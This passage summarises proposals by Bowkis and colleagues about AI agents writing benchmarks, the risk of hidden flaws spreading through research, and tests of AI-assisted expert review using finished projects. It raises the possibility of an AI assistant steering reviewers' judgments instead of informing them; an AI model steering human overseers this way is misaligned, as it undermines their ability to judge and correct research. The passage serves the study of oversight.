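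Benchmarks would lose much of their independence if the agents began to write them. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to happen eventually and warn that a hidden flaw in such a benchmark would spread to all the research that used it. Experts would have to judge whether each new benchmark measured the right thing, and might need AI help to judge that.

Researchers could test assisted review on questions whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ends. An agent would continue a project from its early notes, and reviewers would judge the agent's conclusions without knowing how the real project turned out. Researchers could give only some reviewers an AI assistant, then use the known result to check whether the assistant had informed their judgments or steered them. They could also give assisted non-experts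 problems that only specialists can judge, and use the specialists' answers as the standard. Both tests are practical now, though a good result on finished projects might not carry over to arguments about systems more capable than any studied so far.
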